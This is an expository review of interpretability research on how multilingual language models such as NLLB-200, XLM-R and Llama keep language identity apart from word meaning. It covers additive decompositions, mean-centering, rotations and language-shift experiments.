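# How Multilingual Language Models Separate Language from Meaning

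## What would it mean for a model to keep language and meaning apart?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with a single set of weights. XLM-R, an early example, covers 100 languages, and NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, covers 200. To process sentences about dogs in English, French and Swahili, such a network might store different word knowledge for each language, with nothing linking "dog" to "chien". Or it might represent the animal once and mark the language separately, so that changing only the language marker would translate the word.

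The answer could help explain and correct how these models behave. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Separating Tongue from Thought* that when developers tune a model to follow instructions or behave safely using only English data, the tuning carries over to other languages. Concepts shared across languages would explain why. Models also commonly drift into English or mix languages when the user has asked for something else. Srivastav (2026) argues in *Steering the Language Axis* that understanding how a model represents the choice of language could lead to a fix that doesn't require costly retraining.

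The idea predates multilingual language models. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a small network learns for a word by predicting the words around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained such vectors separately on English and Spanish text and noticed that the words for numbers and for animals were arranged in much the same way in both spaces. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with their translations and fitted the matrix W that minimises the sum of ‖Wx − z‖² over the pairs, where x is the vector of a word and z that of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and looked up the nearest word in the other language. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the correct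 Spanish word came first for 53 percent of the English test words and among the first five for 75 percent. (The "almost 90%" in the abstract applies only to the roughly half of the test words on which the method was most confident.) *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) later reported that the word spaces of different languages do not in general have approximately the same shape. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reported that the best matrix varies from one neighbourhood of the vocabulary to another, so any single W is an approximation.

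Mikolov and his co-authors trained the two spaces separately, so they needed a matrix to rotate and stretch one to fit the other. A multilingual model puts all its languages into one space from the start, which allows a simpler relation in which every French word sits at the same distance and in the same direction from its English counterpart.

### Hidden states and the tools for examining them

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that token's position and other positions, then adds it to the token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. An output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a learned matrix and converts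 the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Much of the early research used encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R. Encoders are trained to guess masked tokens, and they process a whole text at once, so each hidden state draws on the words before and after it. Text generators such as Llama and Gemma write by repeatedly predicting the next token from the preceding ones. This difference affects the meaning of "language identity", the information about which language a hidden state belongs to or will be expressed in. In an encoder, the hidden state of "chien" belongs to a French word. When a generator translates "chien" into Chinese, the last hidden state before the answer follows French input and precedes Chinese output, so researchers have to specify which language they mean. Findings about encoders therefore need to be tested again in generators.

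Four methods recur. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as the language, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to change its output. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into a run on a different input; the resulting change in the output is evidence of what the copied state contained. The logit lens applies the output layer to a hidden state from a middle layer, to see which words that state already makes most likely.

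The probe and the logit lens only observe hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that they can also give different results for the same state, which may lie closest to one language's cluster without decoding into that language. Any claim about a model's latent language, meaning the language its middle layers appear to be in, therefore depends on the method used. Only steering and patching, which intervene in the computation, can show that the model uses the information they alter.

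### The additive model

The simplest way to write down "meaning once, language as a mark" is a sum. Let e(c,l) be the hidden state for concept c in language l, a concept being the meaning that translation-equivalent words share. Then

e(c,l) = mean + concept(c) + language(l) + interaction(c,l)

The mean is the average hidden state over all words and languages. The concept vector for "dog" is the average for "dog" over all languages, minus the mean. The language vector for French is the average for French over all concepts, minus the mean. The interaction is the rest of the hidden state, which depends on the specific combination of concept and language. The additive model is the hypothesis that a hidden state is the sum of these terms, with an interaction small enough to treat as a remainder.

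Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, sets the model out in full for the encoder of NLLB-200, using a table of 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The concept vectors must sum to zero over the concepts, and the language vectors over the languages. Otherwise the split would not be unique, since one could add a constant to every concept vector and subtract it from the mean. With this condition and every cell of the table filled, plain averages give the least-squares fit. The total spread of the hidden states around the mean, measured in squared lengths, is then exactly the sum of the spreads due to concepts, languages and interaction, so one can calculate the share of the variation each term accounts for.

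The difference between two language vectors is a shift vector. Adding the English-to-French shift vector to an English hidden state should turn it into its French counterpart. Mean-centering subtracts each language's average from its hidden states, which removes the overall mean and the language vector and leaves the concept and interaction terms.

Any table of numbers can be written as this sum, so finding language vectors and concept vectors is not evidence that a model keeps language and meaning apart. The hypothesis depends on the size of the interaction, the part that those vectors don't account for, which makes up about three tenths of the variation in Mathewson's encoder. Some of that has little to do with how the network stores words. Concepts don't always match across languages: some languages distinguish a "we" that includes the listener from one that does not, and English uses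 "bark" for both trees and dogs. These mismatches add to the interaction, as do accidents of how words are split into tokens. But the interaction is not just noise. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) applied the same kind of split to words and their parts of speech, without comparing languages, and found an interaction close to zero at layer 0 that grew with depth, of which the surrounding sentence explained only a small part.

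### A toy example

Take a model whose hidden states have three numbers, and two concepts in two languages.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| cat | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |

The mean is (1, 1, 0). The concept vectors are (1, −1, 0) for dog and (−1, 1, 0) for cat, and the language vectors are (0, 0, 1) for English and (0, 0, −1) for French. Each pair sums to zero. Adding the mean, a concept vector and a language vector reproduces each of the four cells exactly, so the interaction is zero throughout. The shift vector from English to French is (0, 0, −2). Adding it to English dog gives (2, 0, −1), which is French dog, and adding it to English cat gives French cat.

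If French cat moves to (0.4, 2, −1), the French average moves too, and the shift vector becomes (0.2, 0, −2). Adding it to English dog gives (2.2, 0, −1), but French dog is at (2, 0, −1). Adding it to English cat gives (0.2, 2, −1), but French cat is at (0.4, 2, −1). The shift now misses both words by 0.2, although only one moved, because averaging spreads the irregularity over all the words. In general, the error for a concept equals its interaction in French minus its interaction in English, which here is −0.1 − 0.1 for dog and 0.1 − (−0.1) for cat. The interaction makes up about a third of one percent of the total variation. Whether an error of 0.2 matters depends on which other words are nearby. With only dog and cat in the space, the nearest French word is still the right one, but a real vocabulary also includes words like wolf and puppy, which might be nearer.

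A change to the example shows why a perfect additive structure may be hard to see. If the third number is 3 for English and −3 for French, the shift vector becomes (0, 0, −6) and still translates both words exactly. But English dog is then closer to English cat than to French dog (cosine similarity 0.69 against −0.38), so anyone who looked only at nearest neighbours would conclude that the model sorts words by language and ignores meaning. After mean-centering, English dog and French dog are both at (1, −1, 0).

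Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that marking thousands of languages need not crowd out meaning. Their construction scales up the toy example: they append a language vector to each concept vector in separate dimensions, with no interaction between the two. They require that every language show the same ranking of similarities among concepts, that a word lie nearer to its translations than to any other concept in any language, and that no two words fall on the same point. The language vectors must therefore be distinct, but not so far apart that they outweigh differences in meaning, as they did in the version with 3 and −3. The number of extra dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 are enough for 7,000. The proof shows that such a space exists, but not that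 training will find it. When Bafna and colleagues trained small encoders on up to 100 languages, the structure got worse on every measure they used in four of eight training set-ups.

### Readable, orthogonal, independently changeable

People who say that a model separates language from meaning may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Readable**: a probe can tell from a hidden state which language it is in.
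- **Orthogonal**: language and concept occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. Dumas and colleagues write this as a hidden state z(C) + z(l), with z(C) in some subspace U and z(l) in the subspace perpendicular to U.
- **Independently changeable**: one can alter the language of what the model produces and leave the concept as it was, and the other way round.

Readability is by far the easiest to establish, and it implies neither of the others. In a rearranged version of the toy example, English dog is still (2, 0, 1) and English cat (0, 2, 1), but French dog is (0, 2, −1) and French cat (2, 0, −1). The third number still identifies the language every time, so a probe would score 100 percent. But dog and cat now have the same average over the two languages, so both concept vectors are zero, and everything that distinguishes the animals is in the interaction. No z(C) is common to both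 languages, so language has nothing to be orthogonal to. Adding the shift vector, which is still (0, 0, −2), to English dog gives (2, 0, −1), the French word for cat, so the shift changes the meaning as well as the language.

A trained model is unlikely to be that extreme, but the gap between reading and the stronger claims also appears in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They used the average hidden state for each language to estimate a subspace of up to ten dimensions meant to contain the language information, then deleted it. In three of the four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the deletion fell to between 24 and 36 percent at the layers they selected, where guessing would give 9 percent. A new probe trained on the edited hidden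 states identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time, so the deletion had removed what the old probe relied on but had left language information in the hidden states. The old probe's failure was also not specific to deleting language information. Deleting the directions of greatest overall variation, chosen without language labels, seriously damaged it in the same three models. Punglia and colleagues conclude that defeating a given probe, removing the information and changing what the model writes are distinct claims, and that each needs its own evidence.

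Srivastav's experiments on Qwen 3.5-2B, a small text generator, show that a direction can separate two languages well without being one the model needs at that layer. At each layer, he found the single direction that best separated English from Chinese sentences. Given Chinese prompts, the model answered with 89 percent Chinese characters. Deleting the direction from an early or middle layer did not change that figure, while deleting it at the last layer reduced it to 18 percent. This does not show that the language information in earlier layers goes unused, because later layers may rebuild the direction from the rest of the hidden state. Experiments by Punglia and colleagues suggest that the hidden state retains plenty of information for doing so.

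A shift vector can translate exactly even when the language direction isn't orthogonal to the differences in meaning. Suppose French dog is (3, 0, −1) and French cat is (1, 2, −1), with the English words as at the start. The shift vector (1, 0, −2) translates both exactly and the interaction is zero, but the language direction now points partly from cat towards dog. Projecting it out therefore removes a tenth of the squared distance between the two words. Adding a vector and projecting one out rely on different properties of the space, so success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the other.

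Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, argue that correlations in the data distort ordinary angles, and correct for this by rescaling the space with the covariance of the output layer's word vectors. In three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they then find that most contrasts between two languages (English against French, say) are nearly perpendicular to contrasts that involve neither language, and that the remaining overlap depends on how closely the languages are related. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, so Marinov and colleagues emphasize the exceptions. Their result also concerns how languages relate to one another, and doesn't show whether language is separate from meaning. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, reported orthogonal language-sensitive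 and language-neutral axes in XLM-R, but the neutral axes they identified encode a token's position and part of speech, which is shared structure that falls well short of a word's meaning.

The everyday version of the question is about independent change, which measuring angles can't establish because the output depends on what the remaining layers do with an altered hidden state. Marinov and colleagues found that adding a language direction steadily raised the odds of words in the target language, as expected, but gave them only limited control over the text the model went on to write. A proper test has to intervene on language and check that the language changed and the meaning did not, then do the reverse for meaning. Dumas and colleagues designed their experiments this way to determine whether the model represents a concept independently of language or always entangled with it.

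## How much of a representation is language and how much is meaning?

The fullest measurement of how much of a hidden state is language and how much is meaning comes from the encoder of NLLB-200. Mathewson used a distilled version with 600 million parameters, twelve encoder layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. He took 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words such as "water", "night" and "eat". Linguists use these words to compare languages because speakers seldom replace them with foreign ones. He ran the word for each concept in each of 135 languages through the encoder and recorded its hidden state after the last layer, averaging over the tokens when a word had several.

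He did this twice, once giving the encoder each word alone and once placing the word in an English sentence, so that the French input read "I saw a chien near the river". Both times he set the source-language tag to the word's language.

| Share of variation (percent) | Word alone | In the English sentence | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7 | 64.4 | 0.7 |
| Language | 25.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
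| Interaction | 29.6 | 31.8 | 98.3 |

As a benchmark, the last column shows how much of the variation the additive model would capture if the hidden states were random, calculated from the size of the table. The comparison is needed because the additive model can be fitted to any complete table. Here it describes 13,635 hidden states with 235 vectors: the mean, 100 free concept vectors and 134 free language vectors (the zero-sum condition determines the last of each kind). These vectors capture about 70 percent of the variation, compared with less than 2 percent if the hidden states were random.

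The English sentence reduces the language share nearly sevenfold. The likely reason is attention, which updates each token using information from the other tokens. Each word placed in the sentence has the same English neighbours, whatever its own language, so the information it takes from them is largely common to all 135 languages and ends up in the mean. The neighbours may also lead the encoder to represent "chien" as a foreign word in an English text. Mathewson did not test these explanations separately. Under either one, the language share depends on a word's context, so no single figure describes the model. People rarely write such mixed sentences. In an ordinary French sentence, the neighbours of "chien" are French, which could well increase the language share.

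### Predicting a word the model was not fitted to

A stricter test of the additive model leaves out one cell of the table, such as French "chien", and predicts its hidden state from the rest. The prediction is the sum of the mean, the concept vector for dog estimated from the other 134 languages, and the language vector for French estimated from the other 100 concepts. Unlike the fit itself, this prediction can fail badly when compared with the real hidden state, because the omitted cell had no influence on the estimates.

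Mathewson does not report such a test, but for a least-squares fit to a complete table, the result can be calculated from the size of the interaction. The error for a hidden cell equals the cell's interaction divided by 1 − 235/13,635, so it is 1.8 percent longer than the interaction. For words given alone, the average squared error would therefore be about 30.6 percent of the total variation, compared with about 75 percent for a guess that used only the French average.

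As in the toy example, how much an error matters depends on how close the neighbouring words are. On average, the squared distance from the prediction to a randomly chosen wrong French word is about four times the squared distance to the right one. The nearest wrong word is harder to rule out than a random one, though, and a list of 101 basic concepts contains few close neighbours. The calculation also assumes that 100 French words are already available for estimating the language vector.

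### Mean-centering and the distance ratio

Mathewson also expressed the result as the ratio of between-concept distance to within-concept distance. The between-concept distance is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the centres of two concepts, taken over all pairs of concepts, where a concept's centre is the mean of its hidden states over all languages. The within-concept distance is the average cosine distance between a concept's hidden states in two languages, taken over all language pairs and concepts. At a ratio near 1, the translations of a word are, on average, about as far apart as the centres of different concepts.

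The ratio is 1.15 for words given alone. It is this low partly because all the hidden states share a large common mean, which makes them point in much the same direction and dominates the angles between them. The language vectors also lower it by pushing translations apart. Subtracting only the overall mean raises the ratio to 1.76, and mean-centering, which also removes the language vectors, raises it to 2.46.

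That last gain comes from translations of the same concept moving closer together. The within-concept distance falls from 0.574 to 0.411, while the between-concept distance, which is the ratio multiplied by the within-concept distance, stays at about 1.01. The shares in the table predict roughly this. After mean-centering, concept accounts for 44.7 of the remaining 74.3 points of variance, or 60 percent, so two translations of a word should have a cosine similarity near 0.6 and a distance near 0.4. With the language vectors still in place, the distance should be near 0.55. The ratio is therefore mostly the variance shares expressed as angles, and the interaction limits how high it can go. In the toy example, which had no interaction, mean-centering would reduce the within-concept distance to zero and make the ratio infinite.

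A permutation test shows that centering doesn't produce the effect by itself. Mathewson shuffled the concept labels separately within each language, which leaves the hidden states unchanged but breaks the match between translations. The ratio fell to 1.01. He also recomputed the within-concept distance using only pairs of languages with different writing systems, since languages with a common script may share word pieces and spellings. Centering then raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.60, slightly more than before, so shared spelling can't explain the clustering. In the English sentence, the ratio started higher, at 2.25, because the sentence had already brought the languages closer together, and centering raised it only to 2.69.

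Mean-centering is older than NLLB-200. In 2019, Telmo Pires and co-authors observed that subtracting the average difference between two languages made translated sentences easier to match. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser followed this up in mBERT and XLM-R in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They applied the additive assumption to whole sentences and estimated the language part by averaging the vectors of up to 110,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. They reasoned that features common to most sentences of a language, such as its function words, survive the averaging, while content that varies from sentence to sentence cancels out.

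Libovický and colleagues tested centering on 3,000 sentences in six languages. For each sentence, they found the closest one in another language and counted how often it was the translation. Centering raised the success rate from 77.6 to 83.8 percent in mBERT and from 88.3 to 92.3 percent in XLM-R. A linear map onto the English space, fitted to between 500 and 3,000 other translated sentences, raised it to 98.3 and 99.6 percent. In mBERT, centering thus removed about 28 percent of the errors, while the map removed more than 90 percent. Because they scored the map on sentences it had not been fitted to, overfitting does not explain its advantage. A good part of what separates languages in these encoders is therefore systematic but not a constant shift.

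Centering did not remove all information about the language either. A linear classifier for 73 languages still identified the language of mBERT's centered sentence vectors 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent before. Libovický and colleagues point out that centering requires knowing the language in advance, so subtracting a different average for each language may itself help the classifier. The vectors also matched meaning only coarsely across languages. When the distance between a German translation and its English source was used to predict how much editing the translation needed, the correlation was 0.005 after centering and 0.163 with the fitted map. A regression trained on the task reached 0.419.

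### Inside the NLLB-200 encoder

Mathewson followed the words through the encoder to see where the shared part emerges, using 39 languages and the English sentence. Convergence, the average cosine similarity between one concept's hidden states in every pair of languages, rose from 0.35 after the first layer to a peak of 0.86 after the eleventh, then dropped to 0.80 after the last. The centered distance ratio climbed most steeply at the seventh layer. Over the next four layers, the concept centers stayed about the same distance apart while translations moved 43 percent closer together.

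The drop at the end comes from particular kinds of word. Pronouns lost 0.15 and verbs 0.09, while nouns that fit the sentence, such as "dog", "tree" and "bird", peaked in the last layer at 0.95 to 0.96. Mathewson suggests that the encoder restores grammatical detail the decoder needs, such as person and number. The English sentence makes the rise in the earlier layers harder to interpret. Each layer adds more information from the surrounding English words to the word's representation, which would bring the languages closer together even if the encoder did nothing to align meanings.

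The two parts also differ in how many dimensions they occupy. Mathewson measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the amounts of variation along each principal direction. If the variation is equal along k directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is k. It was 13.3 for the language vectors of words given alone (18.8 in the English sentence) and 38.7 for the concept vectors. The ten largest directions accounted for 67 percent of the variation among languages but only 40 percent of that among concepts. The length of the word list limits the ratio for concepts, since 101 concept vectors that sum to zero can span at most 100 dimensions, and a larger vocabulary might well need more. The low ratio for languages is more informative because the language vectors could have spanned up to 134 dimensions. Languages differ from one another along relatively few directions. Chang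 and colleagues found a similarly compact language part in XLM-R.

### Which words line up best

Some concepts fit the additive model much better than others. Mathewson compared them by measuring convergence again after removing the overall mean and the three directions of greatest variation, which inflate every cosine. Convergence averaged 0.58 across concepts and ranged from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". The average was 0.77 for words for people, 0.72 for nature, 0.60 for animals, 0.57 for properties, 0.55 for body parts, 0.54 for verbs, and 0.45 for pronouns and words like "this" and "who". These categories explained about a quarter of the differences between concepts. Among the 92 languages in Latin script, similarity of spelling explained about 1 percent and similarity of sound practically nothing.

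Convergence doesn't always indicate shared meaning. Modern international words such as "radio" and "coffee" scored higher than the Swadesh list (0.89 against 0.80, without the correction), but their spellings overlap twice as much. When Mathewson compared basic nouns with other concrete nouns of equally low spelling overlap, such as "hammer" and "needle", the basic nouns scored higher (0.75 against 0.65, with the correction). The gap disappeared once he controlled for the number of tokens per word, which averaged 1.73 for the basic nouns and 2.21 for the others. Part of what the additive model leaves unexplained may therefore reflect tokenization more than differences in meaning.

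The interaction also has structure. For fifteen pairs of related concepts, such as man and woman or eat and drink, Mathewson compared the interactions of the two words within the same language. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.23 for words given alone, and about zero for seven unrelated pairs. Every related pair scored above every unrelated one. If a language's word for "man" is away from the position the additive model predicts, its word for "woman" tends to be off in a similar direction. Giving each language a separate vector for each broad field of meaning would therefore probably fit better than giving it one for the whole vocabulary. High-resource languages were also closer to the rest than low-resource ones, with an average cosine distance of 0.24 against 0.30, which suggests that the amount of training data affects how closely a language follows the common pattern.

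The concept part reflects how the world's languages divide up meaning. Some languages use one word for both "bark" and "skin", and linguists keep databases of such pairs. Pairs of concepts that share a word in three or more language families had an average similarity of 0.37, against 0.29 for pairs that never do, and the gap was the same in languages that have a separate word for each concept. According to the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, languages acquire colour words in a particular order. The direction of greatest variation among eleven colour terms ranks ten of them almost exactly in that order (rank correlation 0.93; grey has no fixed place in it). With only ten terms, this is suggestive at best, and the correlation fell to 0.70, over all eleven terms, when Mathewson controlled for word length. Distances between languages followed distances in pronunciation within a branch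 such as Slavic or Bantu (0.65), but not between unrelated families (0.04).

These results all come from one model, an NLLB-200 encoder, whose training strongly favored aligning languages because a single decoder has to write any of 200 languages from its hidden states. A general text generator has no separate encoder, and it must keep track of which language to write. Mathewson also left out six languages whose hidden states were extreme outliers, which can only have improved the fit.

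### Sentences that group by language in Llama 3.2

Martins and Dunn (2026) studied such a generator in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, calculated an average for each language, and checked which language's average was nearest to each sentence. At every layer, at least 96.5 percent of the sentences in each language were nearest to their own language's average. With transcripts of TED talks, the lowest figure was 92 percent. They conclude that language is the main factor organizing the hidden states throughout the model, including the middle layers that earlier research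 had described as language-neutral.

The additive model predicts this result. Suppose there is no interaction, and the differences between languages are at right angles to the concept vectors. A Spanish sentence then differs from the Spanish average only by its concept vector, and from the Portuguese average by the same concept vector plus a shift vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the second distance is always longer, however short the shift. If the third number in the toy example were 0.1 for English and −0.1 for French, language would account for half a percent of the variation, and every word would still be nearest to its own language's average. The same holds for cosine distance on standardized hidden states, which Martins and Dunn used. Their test therefore shows that a language vector exists at every layer, but not how large it is compared with meaning or how large the interaction is.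 Even if each sentence were closer to unrelated sentences in its own language than to its translation, language and meaning could still be separate, as in the version of the toy example with 3 and −3.

Averaging over a sentence also increases language's share of the variation. The meanings of individual words partly cancel out in the average, while the language vector, which is the same for every token, is unchanged. In NLLB-200, language accounts for 26 percent of the variation among words given alone, and averaging twenty unrelated words would raise that to about 87 percent. The words in a real sentence are related, so the true effect is smaller. A translation encoder in which meaning outweighs language word by word could therefore still produce sentence representations that group mostly by language.

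The two studies would conflict if translations in Llama failed to match up after mean-centering. Martins and Dunn did not run that test, and they say that their results don't rule out shared conceptual information in the middle layers. Their results do contradict the stronger claim that those layers discard language. They trained a classifier to recognize some 200 languages from the hidden states, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.88 in the middle and at the end. By contrast, *AlignX* (2025) describes languages in LLaMA 3 converging up to the middle layers and separating afterwards. That description is based on a two-dimensional picture of the hidden states and is compatible with a language vector that shrinks in the middle without vanishing. In Llama 3.2 1B, too, the language clusters overlapped more at layer 8 than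 at layer 16.

Martins and Dunn also tried 70 strings that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". In most layers, their hidden states lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters, usually nearer to Spanish. When a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence came first, the hidden states of the string itself moved towards that language. The language part of a hidden state can therefore come from context as well as from the word. But the method became unreliable in the last layers. At layer 15, every string was closest to the French average, even after a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. Martins and Dunn had calculated the averages from parliamentary speeches, which evidently did not suit short news sentences. A language vector is an average over one body of text and may not work for another.

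There is evidence for a common language direction in recent generators. In Qwen3-4B, Marinov and colleagues took pairs of words that translate each other and projected the difference between them onto the estimated direction for that pair of languages. The projections averaged near zero for random word pairs, but were clearly positive for English–French and German–English translations and weakly positive for Dutch–Swedish ones. An additive language vector would produce this pattern, but the result shows only that the translations share a direction, not how much of the difference that direction accounts for.

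Repeating the variance calculation on such models could be misleading, however. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, at the layer where languages overlapped most, two directions accounted for 98 percent of the variation, and random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Information about the language was largely in the other directions. A table like the one for NLLB-200 would mostly describe those two directions, and could give language a tiny share even in a model where a probe can easily detect it.

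Holmström and colleagues prefer a measure based on neighbours. They find the five tokens whose hidden states are closest to each token's, then score how often these belong to other languages and how many other languages appear among them. The scale runs from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete mixing. Qwen3-8B scored 0.63 and SmolLM3-3B 0.70, while OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text, scored 0.15. Across the 21 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well training on English tasks carried over to other languages. So tokens of different languages do mix in some recent generative models, even if sentence averages in a smaller model do not. Some of the mixing may come from numbers and names, which look alike in many languages.

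### Rotating one language onto another

Mean-centering corrects only for a shift between languages. A rotation is far more flexible. It turns the whole cloud of one language's hidden states while keeping every distance and angle within the cloud. The Procrustes method computes the exact rotation that best aligns two sets of matched points. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, used it on Llama 2, BLOOMZ, mT0 and Aya 101, with 4,397 noun concepts in English and six other languages. They fitted a rotation onto English using 3,000 of the concepts, applied it to the remaining 1,397, and counted how often the nearest English concept was the right one.

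They also fitted a rotation to all the concepts, including the ones they tested on, to find the best a rotation could do. This ceiling was high for every family except BLOOMZ, and they take it as evidence that concepts have nearly the same arrangement in each language. That is weak evidence, because a rotation has enough free parameters to match many pairs by overfitting. Hidden states in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of concepts, and a rotation in that space has about 13 million free parameters.

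Scores were lower on the held-out concepts. When the hidden states came from a prompt asking for a one-word summary, Llama 2 13B matched 63 percent of abstract French concepts, 26 percent of Japanese ones and 2 percent of Thai ones. Aya 101, which covers 101 languages, matched 58, 36 and 33 percent. Rotations generally carried over best for French and Romanian and worst for Japanese and Thai. Abstract concepts scored higher than physical ones in every model, which seems at odds with the high scores of concrete nouns in NLLB-200. Peng and Søgaard attribute the difference to frequency, because their abstract words occur on average more than three times as often in English Wikipedia as the physical ones. Frequent words tend to be short, so this may be the same effect that token counts had in Mathewson's comparison of nouns.

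A successful rotation is also not evidence for the additive model. If French hidden states have to be rotated as well as shifted to match the English ones, the difference between the languages depends on the concept, which is interaction in the additive model. A rotation can even align languages that don't share a model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared an English and a French model, each trained only on its own language. The nearest French sentence was the right translation 0.2 percent of the time before alignment and 88.7 percent after a single rotation. The two models had learned similar arrangements of meaning, presumably because people write about similar things in both languages, but they had no common space in which one vector could represent the concept of a dog in both languages.

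Later work has used rotations more often than it has retested them. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses them to look for concepts that a language has no word for. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) subtracts each language's average and then rotates the result onto English, which treats the difference between two languages as a shift plus a rotation.

Some differences between models remain even after a rotation aligns their representations. *Double Trouble* (2026) used rotation to align models trained on English and another language with models trained on the same amount of English alone. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts not used in the alignment differently from the English-only models, by more than separate English-only runs differed from each other. "Wedding dress", for instance, was at a different point between red and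 white. A concept vector that several languages share can therefore still depend on which languages the model learned from.

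## Does moving a word's representation along a language direction translate it?

The additive model predicts that adding the English-to-French shift vector to the hidden state of "dog" will make a language model treat the word as "chien". Chang and colleagues tried such shifts between 88 languages in XLM-R. They counted how often the model's predictions changed language, but not how often they were correct translations.

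### The shape and position of languages in XLM-R

They first compared the languages' clouds of hidden states. For each language, they ran 512 passages of web text through the base version of XLM-R, which has twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They described each cloud by its average μ and its directions of greatest variation, the columns of a matrix V. These define an affine subspace, which is a flat slice of the space that passes through the language's average rather than through the origin. The median slice had 335 dimensions. Projection replaces a hidden state x with the nearest point in language A's slice:

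Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

Projecting text in language A onto A's own slice did little harm to the model's predictions, so the slice holds most of what the model uses. Projecting it onto language B's slice did a lot of harm. When Chang and colleagues shifted B's slice to pass through A's average before projecting, the harm in the middle layers was only moderate, so most of the damage had come from the slice's position.

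They also compared the shapes of the clouds. Let K be a language's covariance matrix, which records how far its cloud spreads in every direction. The distance between languages A and B is √(Σ log² λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. It is zero for clouds of identical shape, wherever they lie. To interpret these distances, they calculated how much they would have to rotate or stretch a cloud to put it the same distance from its original form. The distance between Spanish and Chinese in layer eight is equivalent to a rotation of about two degrees or a stretch by a factor of 1.53. The average over all pairs in layers six to eleven is equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees or a stretch by a factor of less than 1.6. The sample somewhat favours small distances, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are African.

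Two clouds can have the same shape even when translations sit in different places within them. In the rearranged toy example, the French words for dog and cat swapped places. The English and French clouds are still identical after mean-centering, but the shift vector moves "dog" to the French word for cat. So the rotation of under five degrees shows that languages use nearly the same directions to a similar extent, but not that they put the same meanings in the same places.

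In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues changed the hidden states of text in language A at one layer and recorded which tokens XLM-R then predicted. They tried adding the shift vector μ_B − μ_A, projecting onto B's slice, and doing both. The combined operation takes a word's deviation from its own language's average, keeps only the part that lies along directions language B uses, and adds it to B's average. They counted a token as belonging to a language if it made up at least one in a million tokens in that language's web text. They set aside 945 tokens that nearly all the languages share, mostly punctuation, numbers and short letter sequences.

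When the hidden states were left unchanged, 75 percent of the predicted tokens were in the original language's vocabulary and 10 percent were in the target language's. The 10 percent consists almost entirely of tokens that the two vocabularies share, since the model hardly ever left the original language. Shifting and projecting together raised the target language's share to 47 percent and cut the original's to 21 percent. Random predictions would have put 5.4 percent in any given language. Shifting alone and projecting alone had smaller effects, about equal to each other. Chang and colleagues suggest that projection helps because hidden states vary a lot along some directions in the original language but hardly at all along them in the target language. Hidden states that are only shifted keep that variation, which may act as noise in the target language.

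These figures are averages over layers and language pairs, and the results varied a lot between pairs. They also don't measure whether the model preserves meaning, so an intervention that made it predict "le" at every position would score perfectly for French.

The differences between the languages' averages did seem to reflect linguistic differences. When Chang and colleagues searched for the axes that best separate the languages, related languages lay near one another, and axes computed at layer eight gave almost the same arrangement for layers five to nine. But they acknowledge that some of the separation may reflect the different topics of each language's web text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by computing language vectors for 19 languages from translations of the same sentences, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Related languages were again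 close, with a cosine distance of 0.024 between Hindi and Urdu and 0.027 between Catalan and Galician. However, Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese also formed a group, although they come from four different families.

### Translating single words in mBERT

Two years before the XLM-R study, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for correct translations in *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020). They studied mBERT, an encoder trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and worked mainly with its output-word vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has one of these vectors, stored as a row of the output layer's matrix. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its output-word vector with the final vector computed for the position being predicted.

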